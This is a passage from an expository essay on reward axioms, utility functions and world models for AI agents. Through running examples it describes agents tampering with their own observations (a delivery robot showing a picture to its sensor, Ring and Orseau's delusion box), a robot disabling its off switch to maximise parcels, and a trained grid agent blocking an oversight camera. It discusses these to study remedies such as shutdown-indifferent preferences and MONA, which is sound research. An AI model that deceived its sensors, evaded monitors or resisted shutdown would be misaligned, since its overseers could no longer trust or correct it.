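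For the reward to depend on the latest step alone, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t placed at the front of each of its histories. The axiom requires that, for all lotteries A and B and every step t,

1/(γ(t) + 1) (t·A) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) B ∼ 1/(γ(t) + 1) (t·B) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) A.

The number γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the discount for that step. If it is 1, both sides are even coin tosses between A and B. The step t comes before A on one side and before B on the other, and the agent must not mind which of the two it delays, even if it likes one far more. In terms of utilities, the axiom is easier to read:

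u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier step can shrink the difference in value between two futures but can't reverse it. For example, suppose a delivery is worth 10 and a return to the depot is worth 4. If the agent first waits at a level crossing, with a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9, the delivery is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the return −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. The difference shrinks from 6 to 5.4, which is 0.9 × 6.

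Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are Markov rewards r and discounts γ for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

We derive rewards from the axioms by taking A to be the history h and B to be the empty history, whose utility we set to 0. If we call the utility of the single step t its reward, the second form of the axiom becomes this equation. The discount can vary from step to step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to the more common case of a constant discount.

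### Whether rationality requires the fifth axiom

The robot with the free samples breaks the fifth axiom, under which earlier steps can't reverse a preference. After visiting number 12 it would rather visit number 16, and after visiting number 16 it would rather visit number 12, so no single ranking of the two visits fits both cases. Sharing the samples out fairly isn't irrational, though, and the robot's preferences over whole histories satisfy the four axioms. Machina's mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat and refuses a second toss, so what she prefers now also depends on the past.

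The axiom is close to a simpler condition called memorylessness, under which an agent's ranking of possible futures never depends on what has already happened. The two are equivalent if discounts may exceed 1, except at steps after which nothing matters. Memorylessness makes rewards easy to compute because the agent can forget its past. But an agent that remembers its past and cares about it has not clearly made a mistake.

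One might worry that such an agent will keep abandoning its own plans. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes a case where forgetting causes that problem. An agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 if it happens today, and half as much for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding the two kinds of value gives these totals:

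| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day the table looks the same, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. An agent that remembers when it started can avoid this by continuing to value each day as it did on the first. On the second day, play then counts for 0.25 and work for 0.27, so the agent works.

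Suppose we combine several objectives with different discounts, and we want the combination to satisfy the four axioms, stay consistent over time, and be indifferent whenever every objective is. Pitis proves that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, can always do this. A household robot that serves both a patient and an impatient person would therefore need rewards that depend on its history. Pitis leaves open whether there is one correct discount that everybody ought to have, which would remove the difficulty. If there is no such discount, plausible requirements of rationality count against Markov rewards here. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also sets out axioms for preferences that depend on the full history but never conflict with the agent's later preferences.

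We can also save the fifth axiom by changing what an observation contains. If the robot has a display showing the house it visited last, a reward of 1 for visiting the other house depends only on the latest step. The robot behaves as before but now satisfies all five axioms. This is another redescription, which the engineers make when they decide what the robot's memory will hold. It shares a drawback with Savage's theory, because the theorem requires preferences over every sequence of steps, including sequences in which the robot visits number 12 and the display immediately shows number 16.

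### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They define one type of task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible value and every other policy has a lower value.

Their small example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For example, the robot comes to two junctions and must turn left at exactly one of them. Suppose the reward for each turn depends only on the junction and the direction. LR means turning left and then right, and so on.

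1. LR and RL must both earn the maximum, say m.
2. LL and RR consist of the same four turns as LR and RL, paired differently, so their values also add up to 2m.
3. Neither can be worth more than m, so both are worth exactly m.

Any reward that makes the acceptable policies best therefore makes the forbidden ones best too. Letting LR and RL have different values doesn't help, because the values of two policies that are both worse than LR and RL couldn't add up to the same total. A similar problem arises when a robot in a grid must always move in the same direction but may pick any of the four. If it observes only its position, no Markov reward can put those four policies above all the rest.

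Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does. Its running time stays manageable as the problem grows. They tested it on random tasks in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 tasks per setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward, and fewer tasks had one when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately even though no single reward works in both, so a designer needs to know which environment the agent will be in.

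Bowling and colleagues point out that the two-state task violates the fifth axiom. The difficulty disappears if the robot can see at the second junction which way it turned at the first. They exclude another of the 2021 examples, in which one policy must rank above a second that differs only in a state the agent never reaches, because both policies produce the same histories.

Later results suggest that tasks a single Markov reward can't express are common. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, and found that most tasks in each class are of this kind. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that designers can characterize any set of deterministic policies with several rewards at once, although Bowling and colleagues note that using several rewards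 means giving up at least one axiom.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom. Utilities then become lists of numbers, in which a later number matters only if the earlier ones are tied. A delivery robot that puts avoiding collisions first will choose a 0.1 per cent risk of a collision over a 0.2 per cent risk, however many fewer parcels it delivers as a result. Completeness may be doubtful too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to deny that goals can be incomparable.

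Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as one language among many for writing goals down. On their account, the numbers have no meaning on their own and only express a ranking of policies, so two different reward functions can express the same goal. Suppose engineers want a robot to reach a door and, as a hint, give it a point for each metre it moves towards the door. The robot does best by driving back and forth to collect points. If it also loses a point for each metre it moves away, the hints no longer distort the goal. Abel and Ho list the axioms that goals should satisfy as an open question, which counts against any claim that rationality constraints already establish rewards as the right form for an agent's goals.

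### A parcel and a picture

Bowling and colleagues allow a goal to concern either the agent's observations or its designer's. The difference matters when the agent can interfere with its sensors.

Suppose the delivery robot can either try to deliver the parcel or hold a picture of a parcel in front of the door sensor. If it tries to deliver the parcel, it has a 90 per cent chance of success, and the sensor will correctly report whether the parcel has arrived. If it holds up the picture, the sensor will certainly report a delivery, but the parcel will still be in the van. We can give the robot a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and define success in three ways.

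| What the utility depends on | Try to deliver | Show the picture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations: the sensor reports a parcel | 0.9 | 1 | picture |
| Modelled world states: the parcel is at the door | 0.9 | 0 | delivery |
| Actions: the robot carries out its delivery routine | 1 | 0 | delivery |

All three robots know the same facts, give the same probabilities and satisfy the four axioms. The first would try to deliver only if the picture worked less than 90 per cent of the time. The second and third make the same choice here, but they would part company if a new routine raised the chance of success to 99 per cent. The second would switch to it, while the third would stick to the old routine. (Shah's construction, which gives a utility of 1 to whatever a policy does, extends the third row to whole histories.)

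The second robot depends on having a good model. If it wrongly thinks the sensor never makes mistakes, it will give the picture a utility of 1 too, and choose it. It chooses the picture whenever it thinks there is more than a 90 per cent chance that the parcel will be at the door after it shows the picture. So defining utility over the world makes the robot care about parcels without ensuring that its beliefs about where they are will be accurate.

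### The delusion box

AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, has the same weakness as the first robot. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs a higher probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all these environments, weighted by their probabilities. But AIXI receives its reward as part of its observations, and it places no value on what caused them beyond that reward.

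Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents like AIXI a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The robot's picture is a crude version. They argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the box, in these steps:

1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it. The highest possible reward is 1.
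2. Using the box is worth at least P, since the box, if it exists, can always show a reward of 1.
3. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P)·1.
4. The first number is larger once P exceeds 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.9, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 91 per cent sure that it has one.

The same thing happens to an agent that ignores rewards and wants to reach a particular goal, if it recognizes the goal by its observations. It programs the box to show the goal as reached. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly makes them monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these claims but don't fully prove them. The knowledge-seeker is an important exception, since its utility also depends on the history of its observations and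 actions. It is protected because false observations don't give it the knowledge it wants.

### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then works out utility from what the model contains. If q is the most probable model given the history h, and z stands for a possible sequence of hidden states in that model, the formula is

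u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q)·u_q(h, z),

where the sum covers every z. For the robot, the only hidden fact that matters is whether the parcel is at the door, so utility is just the probability that it is. Suppose the sensor reports a parcel. If the robot has driven to the door and unloaded, its model might make that probability 0.98. If the robot knows it has just put up a picture and left the parcel in the van, the probability is 0, though the report is the same.

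Hibbard's agent, like AIXI, has a utility function over histories, but it evaluates them by what they imply about the parcel. Two histories with different observations are therefore equally good if they lead to the same conclusions about it, and two with the same final observation can differ in value. The calculation has to include actions because the robot's action is its best evidence that the picture is fake. Hibbard compares this with caring about dogs in another room. Their owner can't see or hear them, but believes they are resting and is content for that reason.

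Hibbard demonstrates the method with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it stops every agent of this kind from deluding itself. The method also depends on an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that an agent with an inaccurate model will have more basic problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. That is true of large errors, but a robot could model streets and pistols very well and still model its own door sensor poorly, and an error about the sensor is the kind that would let it gain utility by deluding itself.

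The designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions and pictures of the people it should care about. The agent matches these to things in its model, and if nothing matches, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expects future systems to learn models of society too complex for any human to understand, so it may be hard to check whether the match is correct.

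### When the model changes

Even a successful match may not last, because an agent that keeps learning may replace its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc asked what should then happen to a utility function that refers to the old model's states. He looked for a correspondence between old and new states under which actions have effects that are as similar as possible in both models. Each new state then takes the utility of the old state it corresponds to, or an average if it corresponds partly to several.

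Suppose the robot's old model has two places, the depot and the door, with utilities of 0 and 1. Its new model adds a gate between them. If the gate corresponds equally to the depot and the door, the gate gets a utility of 0.5. The robot can plan again, but nobody has decided that a parcel left at the gate is half as good as a delivery.

The case is harder when the old model had only the state "parcel-shaped thing at the door", with a utility of 1, and the new model distinguishes parcels from pictures of parcels. If the robot's actions move both in the same way, a comparison of how actions work will match both to the old state and give both a utility of 1, although the designers would want the picture to have 0. Jeffrey's theory does require the average of the new utilities, weighted by probability, to equal the old one. If 95 per cent of such things are parcels, utilities of 1 and 1 meet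 this requirement, but so do 1.05 for a parcel and 0.05 for a picture, because 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. Consistency with the old preferences can't settle how much the difference matters, because those preferences did not distinguish parcels from pictures, so the agent needs further instructions or training.

### Histories that end

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, removed the fixed link between AIXI and rewards. Their version maximizes the expected value of any utility function over histories, so long as the function is continuous. Roughly, this means that events in the very distant future can make only a very small difference. They prove that a best policy then exists. Without continuity there may be none. If the agent can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t on day t, it always does better to wait another day. (Demski's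 button, which is worth 10 on any day and −10 if nobody ever presses it, isn't continuous either, although there the agent can simply press it at once.)

Some of the programs that the more general agent considers predict a history up to a certain point and make no predictions after that. We could interpret this as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. AIXI's designers could mostly ignore this kind of outcome, but the more general agent has to deal with it.

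Wyeth and Hutter's example shows that the interpretation can change which action an agent chooses. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for one half on the first step, a quarter on the second, and so on, so always taking the safe action is worth 1. If an ended history is worth only the rewards already collected, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe one. On the other interpretation, the agent assumes that an ended history continues in the worst way it can imagine. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, and the agent chooses it. We can describe both agents as maximizing expected utility, but they assign different utilities to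 a history that ends.

Elliott Thornley, who argued that there are no coherence theorems, has proposed using the length of histories to keep agents from resisting shutdown. Thornley's agents have preferences only between histories of equal length. If shutdown comes in the evening, they prefer delivering ten parcels before it to delivering nine. But they have no preference between any history that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening.

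This has to be a preferential gap, like the one between the apple and the orange, because an indifferent robot would avoid the noon shutdown for one extra parcel. Designers therefore build these agents to violate completeness.

Such an agent compares gambles by how well each does for a given length, and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose the robot can leave its off switch alone or spend some time disabling it.

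| Option | Chance of noon shutdown | Parcels by noon | Chance of evening shutdown | Parcels by evening | Average parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 4 | 50% | 10 | 7 |
| Disable the switch | 10% | 3 | 90% | 9 | 8.4 |

A robot that maximizes the average number of parcels disables the switch. Thornley's robot compares its options separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the switch alone yields 4 parcels rather than 3 if the shutdown comes at noon, and 10 rather than 9 if it comes in the evening, so the robot leaves it alone.

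In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train this pattern in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Simple agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The reward for the coins shrank if an agent kept choosing histories of the same length. The agents learned to collect coins effectively for each length and to choose between lengths more or less at random. The results don't show whether a much more capable system would learn the same preferences. The restriction also doesn't fix other faults. If the robot's utility depends on its sensor, it will still prefer the picture to the parcel when the two histories are the same length. The designers also have to define when a history ends, for instance if the robot has started a copy of itself on another machine.

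### Training on short horizons

Designers can also limit how far into the future rewards count when training an agent. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive many steps later. This lets an agent discover long plans, including plans for earning reward in ways its designers didn't intend. MONA credits an action only with the reward at that step and an overseer's score for how useful the action looks for the future.

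Suppose that on Monday the robot can either load its van or stick a picture over the sensor, and that rewards arrive on Tuesday. Ordinary training credits Monday's picture with the reward from Tuesday's false report. Under MONA, the picture gets only the overseer's score. If the overseer gives 0.8 for loading the van and 0.1 for covering the sensor, training will favour loading the van. The overseer doesn't need to work out what the picture is for, as long as they see no reason to approve of it.

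*MONA* tested a similar case in a small grid world, where an agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole and a camera was supposed to stop it after the first one. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more than one. With MONA, it pushed in only one box, as the designers intended. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training encouraged tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed that incentive by no longer giving the tests credit for the program's later success.

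The method makes the agent's foresight depend on the overseer's. Training won't reinforce a surprising first move if the overseer doesn't anticipate the excellent result it leads to. MONA also doesn't deal with tricks that take only one step. If the picture earns a reward of 1 as soon as the robot puts it up, while an attempt at delivery earns 0.9 on average, a short horizon gives the robot no reason to prefer delivery. Only the overseer's score could do that. Rewarding one step at a time also doesn't guarantee an agent that cares about only one step, since the trained agent may come to value something other than what training rewards.

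## What competent performance requires an agent to represent

Designers have more choice about what an agent's utility depends on than about what the agent must know to succeed. According to several recent theorems, an agent that performs well enough must have learned a world model, meaning a representation of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. These theorems don't assume that the agent's preferences obey any axioms. If every capable agent had to distinguish the same states to succeed, that would partly determine which outcomes agents represent, a question coherence leaves open.

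### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. The environment is a set of variables that affect one another. A tester who knows the agent's utility function intervenes on these variables, for instance by fixing one at a chosen value, tells the agent about the change, and observes its decision. The agent's regret is the gap between the expected utility of its decision and that of the best possible one. Their theorem assumes that regret is at most δ after every intervention in a large class.

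Suppose the delivery robot can leave a parcel with a neighbour or on the customer's step. Leaving it with the neighbour is worth 0.6. Leaving it on the step is worth 1 if the step stays dry and 0 if it gets wet. The step gets wet only when it rains, and then with probability p. In a simulation, a tester sets the chance of rain to α, tells the robot, and raises α from 0. The step option is worth 1 − αp on average, so a robot with no regret switches to the neighbour when 1 − αp = 0.6. If it switches at α = 0.5, then p = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

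Richens and Everitt combine many such switching points to recover the causes and probabilities of everything that influences the agent's utility. The recovery is exact when regret is zero, apart from rare, finely balanced cases, and the error grows in proportion to δ when regret is small. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for low-regret decisions.

The robot's utility function doesn't mention rain, but the robot has to take account of rain because it affects the step. So competence can force an agent to register differences that it doesn't care about for their own sake. But this requirement covers only the causes of utility. The colour of the customer's door makes no difference to the parcel, so the theorem doesn't require the robot to take account of it.

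The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the relevant variables, such as the robot's choice, which doesn't make the step wet. It also requires the agent to be highly adaptable. Levine notes that a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will cool the room when it should heat it. The thermostat did its original job without a model of what its output was connected to, and needed one only when the wiring changed.

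### Pursuing goals with many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have.

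To see how a tester extracts a probability, suppose somebody answers a certain doorbell 30 per cent of the time. The tester gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left, then ring ten times and get at most r answers, or turn right, then ring ten times and get more than r. The first turn commits the robot to one of these two ways.

| r | Chance of at most r answers | Chance of more than r answers | Better first turn |
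|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at r = 3 only if the chance of an answer is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred rings, the tester could narrow this to a range about one percentage point wide. A robot with a failure rate δ of 0.4 might already turn left at r = 2, since the 0.38 chance of success from turning left is more than 60 per cent of the 0.62 chance from turning right. The estimate is then less precise, but still useful.

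In general, if P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, and P̂ is the tester's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each ring involves two sub-goals, ringing the bell and getting the required result, and the first turn adds one more, so fifty rings make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the error is then at most 0.07. With 5,000 rings, which make the goal about a hundred times longer, the error is at most 0.007. Even if δ is 0.9, the two bounds are 0.2 and 0.02.

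The proof needs success on only about n goals of this kind. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the probabilities the researchers recovered were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result depends on the length of the task. An agent that only has to succeed at the next step can pick the bell more likely to bring an answer, and it will pick the same bell whether the chances are 30 and 20 per cent or 90 and 20. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices place no limits on what any individual probability could be, even if it always chooses perfectly.

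### Limited sight and uneven skills

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for its first turn achieves at least half the best success rate on every doorbell goal but reveals nothing. The theorem also holds if the agent can't see what state it is in. After the first turn, the robot can wander at random until it happens to have rung the bell often enough, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. It only needs to know how likely an answer is, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has.

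What a competent agent has to represent depends on whether its goals are stated in terms of what actually happens or only what it observes. If the goals concern only its observations, and every state of the world looks the same to it, the agent can perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. So when designers choose between rewarding what happens to parcels and rewarding sensor readings, they also affect what a competent agent has to know.

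In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumed good average performance instead of success on every goal, and showed that this can require memory. Suppose a robot's door sensor reports a parcel. There is a 95 per cent chance that the parcel is there if the robot has just unloaded one, but a 5 per cent chance if it has just held up a picture of one. A robot that remembers only the latest reading must bet the same way on whether the parcel is there in both cases. If the cases are equally common, it wins half its bets, while a robot that remembers what it did wins 95 per cent. To perform well, the robot must therefore remember enough to tell the two histories apart.

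Nayebi also shows that two agents that approach perfect performance on the same tests, and draw only the distinctions those tests require, must divide up their histories in the same way, whatever internal labels they use. Of these results, this comes closest to showing that good agents must represent the world alike. But it holds only relative to a set of tests, and Nayebi accepts that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

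Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents perform too unevenly to meet one failure rate on every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent whose actions are fixed by the current state and the goal will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some long enough goal. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum goal depth, but it means we can't assume such an agent keeps the same failure rate when its goals get longer. An agent in an online shop may handle the login page perfectly and have a completely wrong model of pages it never needs.

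Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. Their algorithm requires the transition's true probability, so it is better for checking an agent than for learning about the world from the agent. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that competence on a fixed distribution of tasks implies a partial world model.

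### What an agent can ignore

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose. Research on state abstraction examines which states an agent can treat as one and still act well. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a range of these abstractions. The strictest merges two states only if they give the same rewards and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. The loosest merges all states in which the same action is best. If a robot should turn left at one junction to avoid roadworks and at another to reach a customer, the loosest abstraction treats the two junctions as one.

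The value-equivalence principle applies a similar idea to learned models. A Bellman update calculates the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A model can therefore be wrong about where an action leads, as long as it only confuses states of equal value.

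An example with four states shows how this depends on the reward. The parcel is at the depot, at number 12, at number 16, or with the customer. From the depot, turning left takes it to number 12 with probability 0.9 and to number 16 otherwise, and turning right reverses these probabilities. The customer then collects it from whichever house it reaches. Reward A gives 1 point for collection from either house. Reward B gives 1 point for collection from number 12 and 0.5 for collection from number 16. Each step of delay multiplies later rewards by 0.9.

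| Value | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel at number 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel at number 16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Turning left at the depot | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Turning right at the depot | 0.9 | 0.495 |

Under reward A, we can merge the two houses into a single outcome, "neighbour", without losing any value. A model in which both turns always lead to number 16 is value equivalent to the true model, although it is wrong about the left turn nine times out of ten. Under reward B, the robot has to tell the houses apart, even though the streets are the same. The same model assigns both turns a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot may turn right and lose 0.36.

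If reward B gave 0.99 for number 16, merging the houses would reduce the robot's reward by less than 0.01. Such small losses are hard to guarantee in general. The bound in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) allows a loss of 5.6 when there are three states after merging and differences of up to 0.01 within them, although this robot can never get more than 1.

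Fine distinctions also take more computing, as Bales pointed out. A full model stores a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, so each additional yes-or-no feature quadruples its size. Planning also takes more computing as trajectories get longer, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Walsh, Li and Littman note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that agents usually find solutions faster when they ignore irrelevant information. Which information is irrelevant depends on the reward. Grimm argues that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model.

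An agent can't safely treat different states as the same once it has to handle enough different rewards. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied Q-values, an agent's estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. In a maze with one goal, Q-values depend only on the distance to the goal, so they can't reveal which of two equally distant squares a move leads to. Adding goals in other places can distinguish the two squares. If an action always has the same result in a given state, Q-values for a single goal without such ties are enough to identify the whole model of where actions lead. If chance is involved, their proofs require at least as many goals as states.

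In their experiments, far fewer goals were often enough. They trained a simulated robot arm on four goals that concerned only its position, then extracted a model from its Q-values. The model was accurate enough for almost perfect planning towards particular rotation speeds, which training had never rewarded. So an agent may register much more than its rewards require.

### Knowing about a difference and caring about it

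In all these theorems, the tester knows the goal in advance. Planning derives actions from a goal and a model, whereas the theorems show how to derive a model from the goal and the agent's actions. Levine notes that if we know only the actions, many combinations of goal and model will fit. For example, if a parcel left with the neighbour were worth 0.8 instead of 0.6, the robot's switch at a 50 per cent chance of rain would imply that it expects rain to soak the step 40 per cent of the time, not 80.

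The tester also supplies the states. A tester who lists only "neighbour" as a state can't ask for a delivery to number 12, so success on the goals the tester can set won't show whether the robot can tell the houses apart.

The theorems also don't show that an agent stores its model in a readable form. Like the robot that copied another's choices into a table, a robot could look up its first turn for every doorbell goal. The tester could still recover the figure of 0.3, even though that number needn't appear in the table. Richens and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which revises an older claim that every good controller of a system must be a model of it, concludes only that we can interpret a successful controller as having a model. We would need measurements to find one inside a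 trained network.

Once somebody has fixed the states and the goals, performance therefore constrains what an agent registers quite strongly, but it puts much less constraint on what the agent cares about. A robot that can follow either "get the parcel to the door" or "make the sensor report a parcel" has to know how parcels and pictures of parcels affect the sensor. That knowledge serves both instructions equally well and doesn't determine what the robot would do without instructions. Letcher and colleagues found something similar in a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. Training it on goals about speed produced almost the same model as training it on goals about position.

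What an agent registers limits what it can act on. A robot that represents the two neighbours as one can't deliberately favour number 12 until it learns to tell them apart. But an agent can act on a difference it can't observe. The wandering robot could pursue answers to a doorbell without ever observing one, because its model included them and their probabilities.

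## What trained agents come to value

In the theorems about world models, the tester supplies the agent's goal. To find out which goal an agent has learned from training, researchers have to test it in a situation where two goals that led to the same actions in training would lead to different ones. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the agents for getting the coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they ran to the end of the level and often passed the coin.

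On the training levels, an agent got the coin if and only if it reached the end of the level. Rewarding agents for reaching the end would have produced exactly the same rewards as rewarding them for getting the coin, so in training the two goals were one outcome. They became separate outcomes only when somebody moved the coin. Which one an agent had learned to pursue depended on what was easier for its network to learn.

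### Coloured shapes in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same ambiguity systematically. Their agents saw pictures of small mazes, gained 1 point for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 12 objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents.

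An agent that learns to reach a red cross may have learned to prefer red objects, crosses, or both. To find out, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 mazes with each pair.

These 108 agents had only ever seen one object at a time, so their choices between two could have been haphazard. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score s for each agent, and assuming that

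P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

This is a probabilistic version of transitivity. If an agent picks A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the scores imply that it will pick A over C nine times in ten. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted the agent's favourite in an average of 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs across 298 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. If an agent's preference in each pair were unrelated to its preferences in the others, the scores would be right about half the time.

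The test measures coherence over a particular list of outcomes, the 24 plain objects. An agent that cared about what it had turned down, like Maurice with his holidays, might choose in circles and score badly on this test. The high figure is therefore some evidence that the plain objects are a good list of outcomes for these agents. Scoring colour and shape separately predicts their choices nearly as well as scoring each object. Brown and Young measured the error between predicted and actual choice frequencies, with 0 for a perfect prediction. Treating every result as equally likely gives an error of 0.368. Fitting a separate score to each object for each agent reduces the error to 0.092, while using the sum of a colour score and a shape score reduces it to 0.125.

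These agents' choices are coherent, presumably because their networks respond to the same colours and shapes in every maze. Nobody had penalized the agents for cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or tried to exploit them through trades.

### Equally coherent agents with different values

The agents hardly differ in coherence. Their average is 89.73 per cent, with a typical spread of about 3 points (the standard error of 0.18 points × √298 agents). Their preferences vary far more. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference about diamonds. Across the single-stage agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

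Early values also persisted. An agent that Brown and Young trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond and then a red cross, the agent came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target and then stops. Each feature gets a share of the increase that depends on how quickly the network learns about it:

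increase for a feature = (target − current value of the object) × k / (k for the colour + k for the shape).

Here k is the feature's learning strength, fitted at about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds. If we set the target at 1, start every value at 0 and ignore the smaller effects that features have on one another, we get these values.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
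| Red cross | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 |
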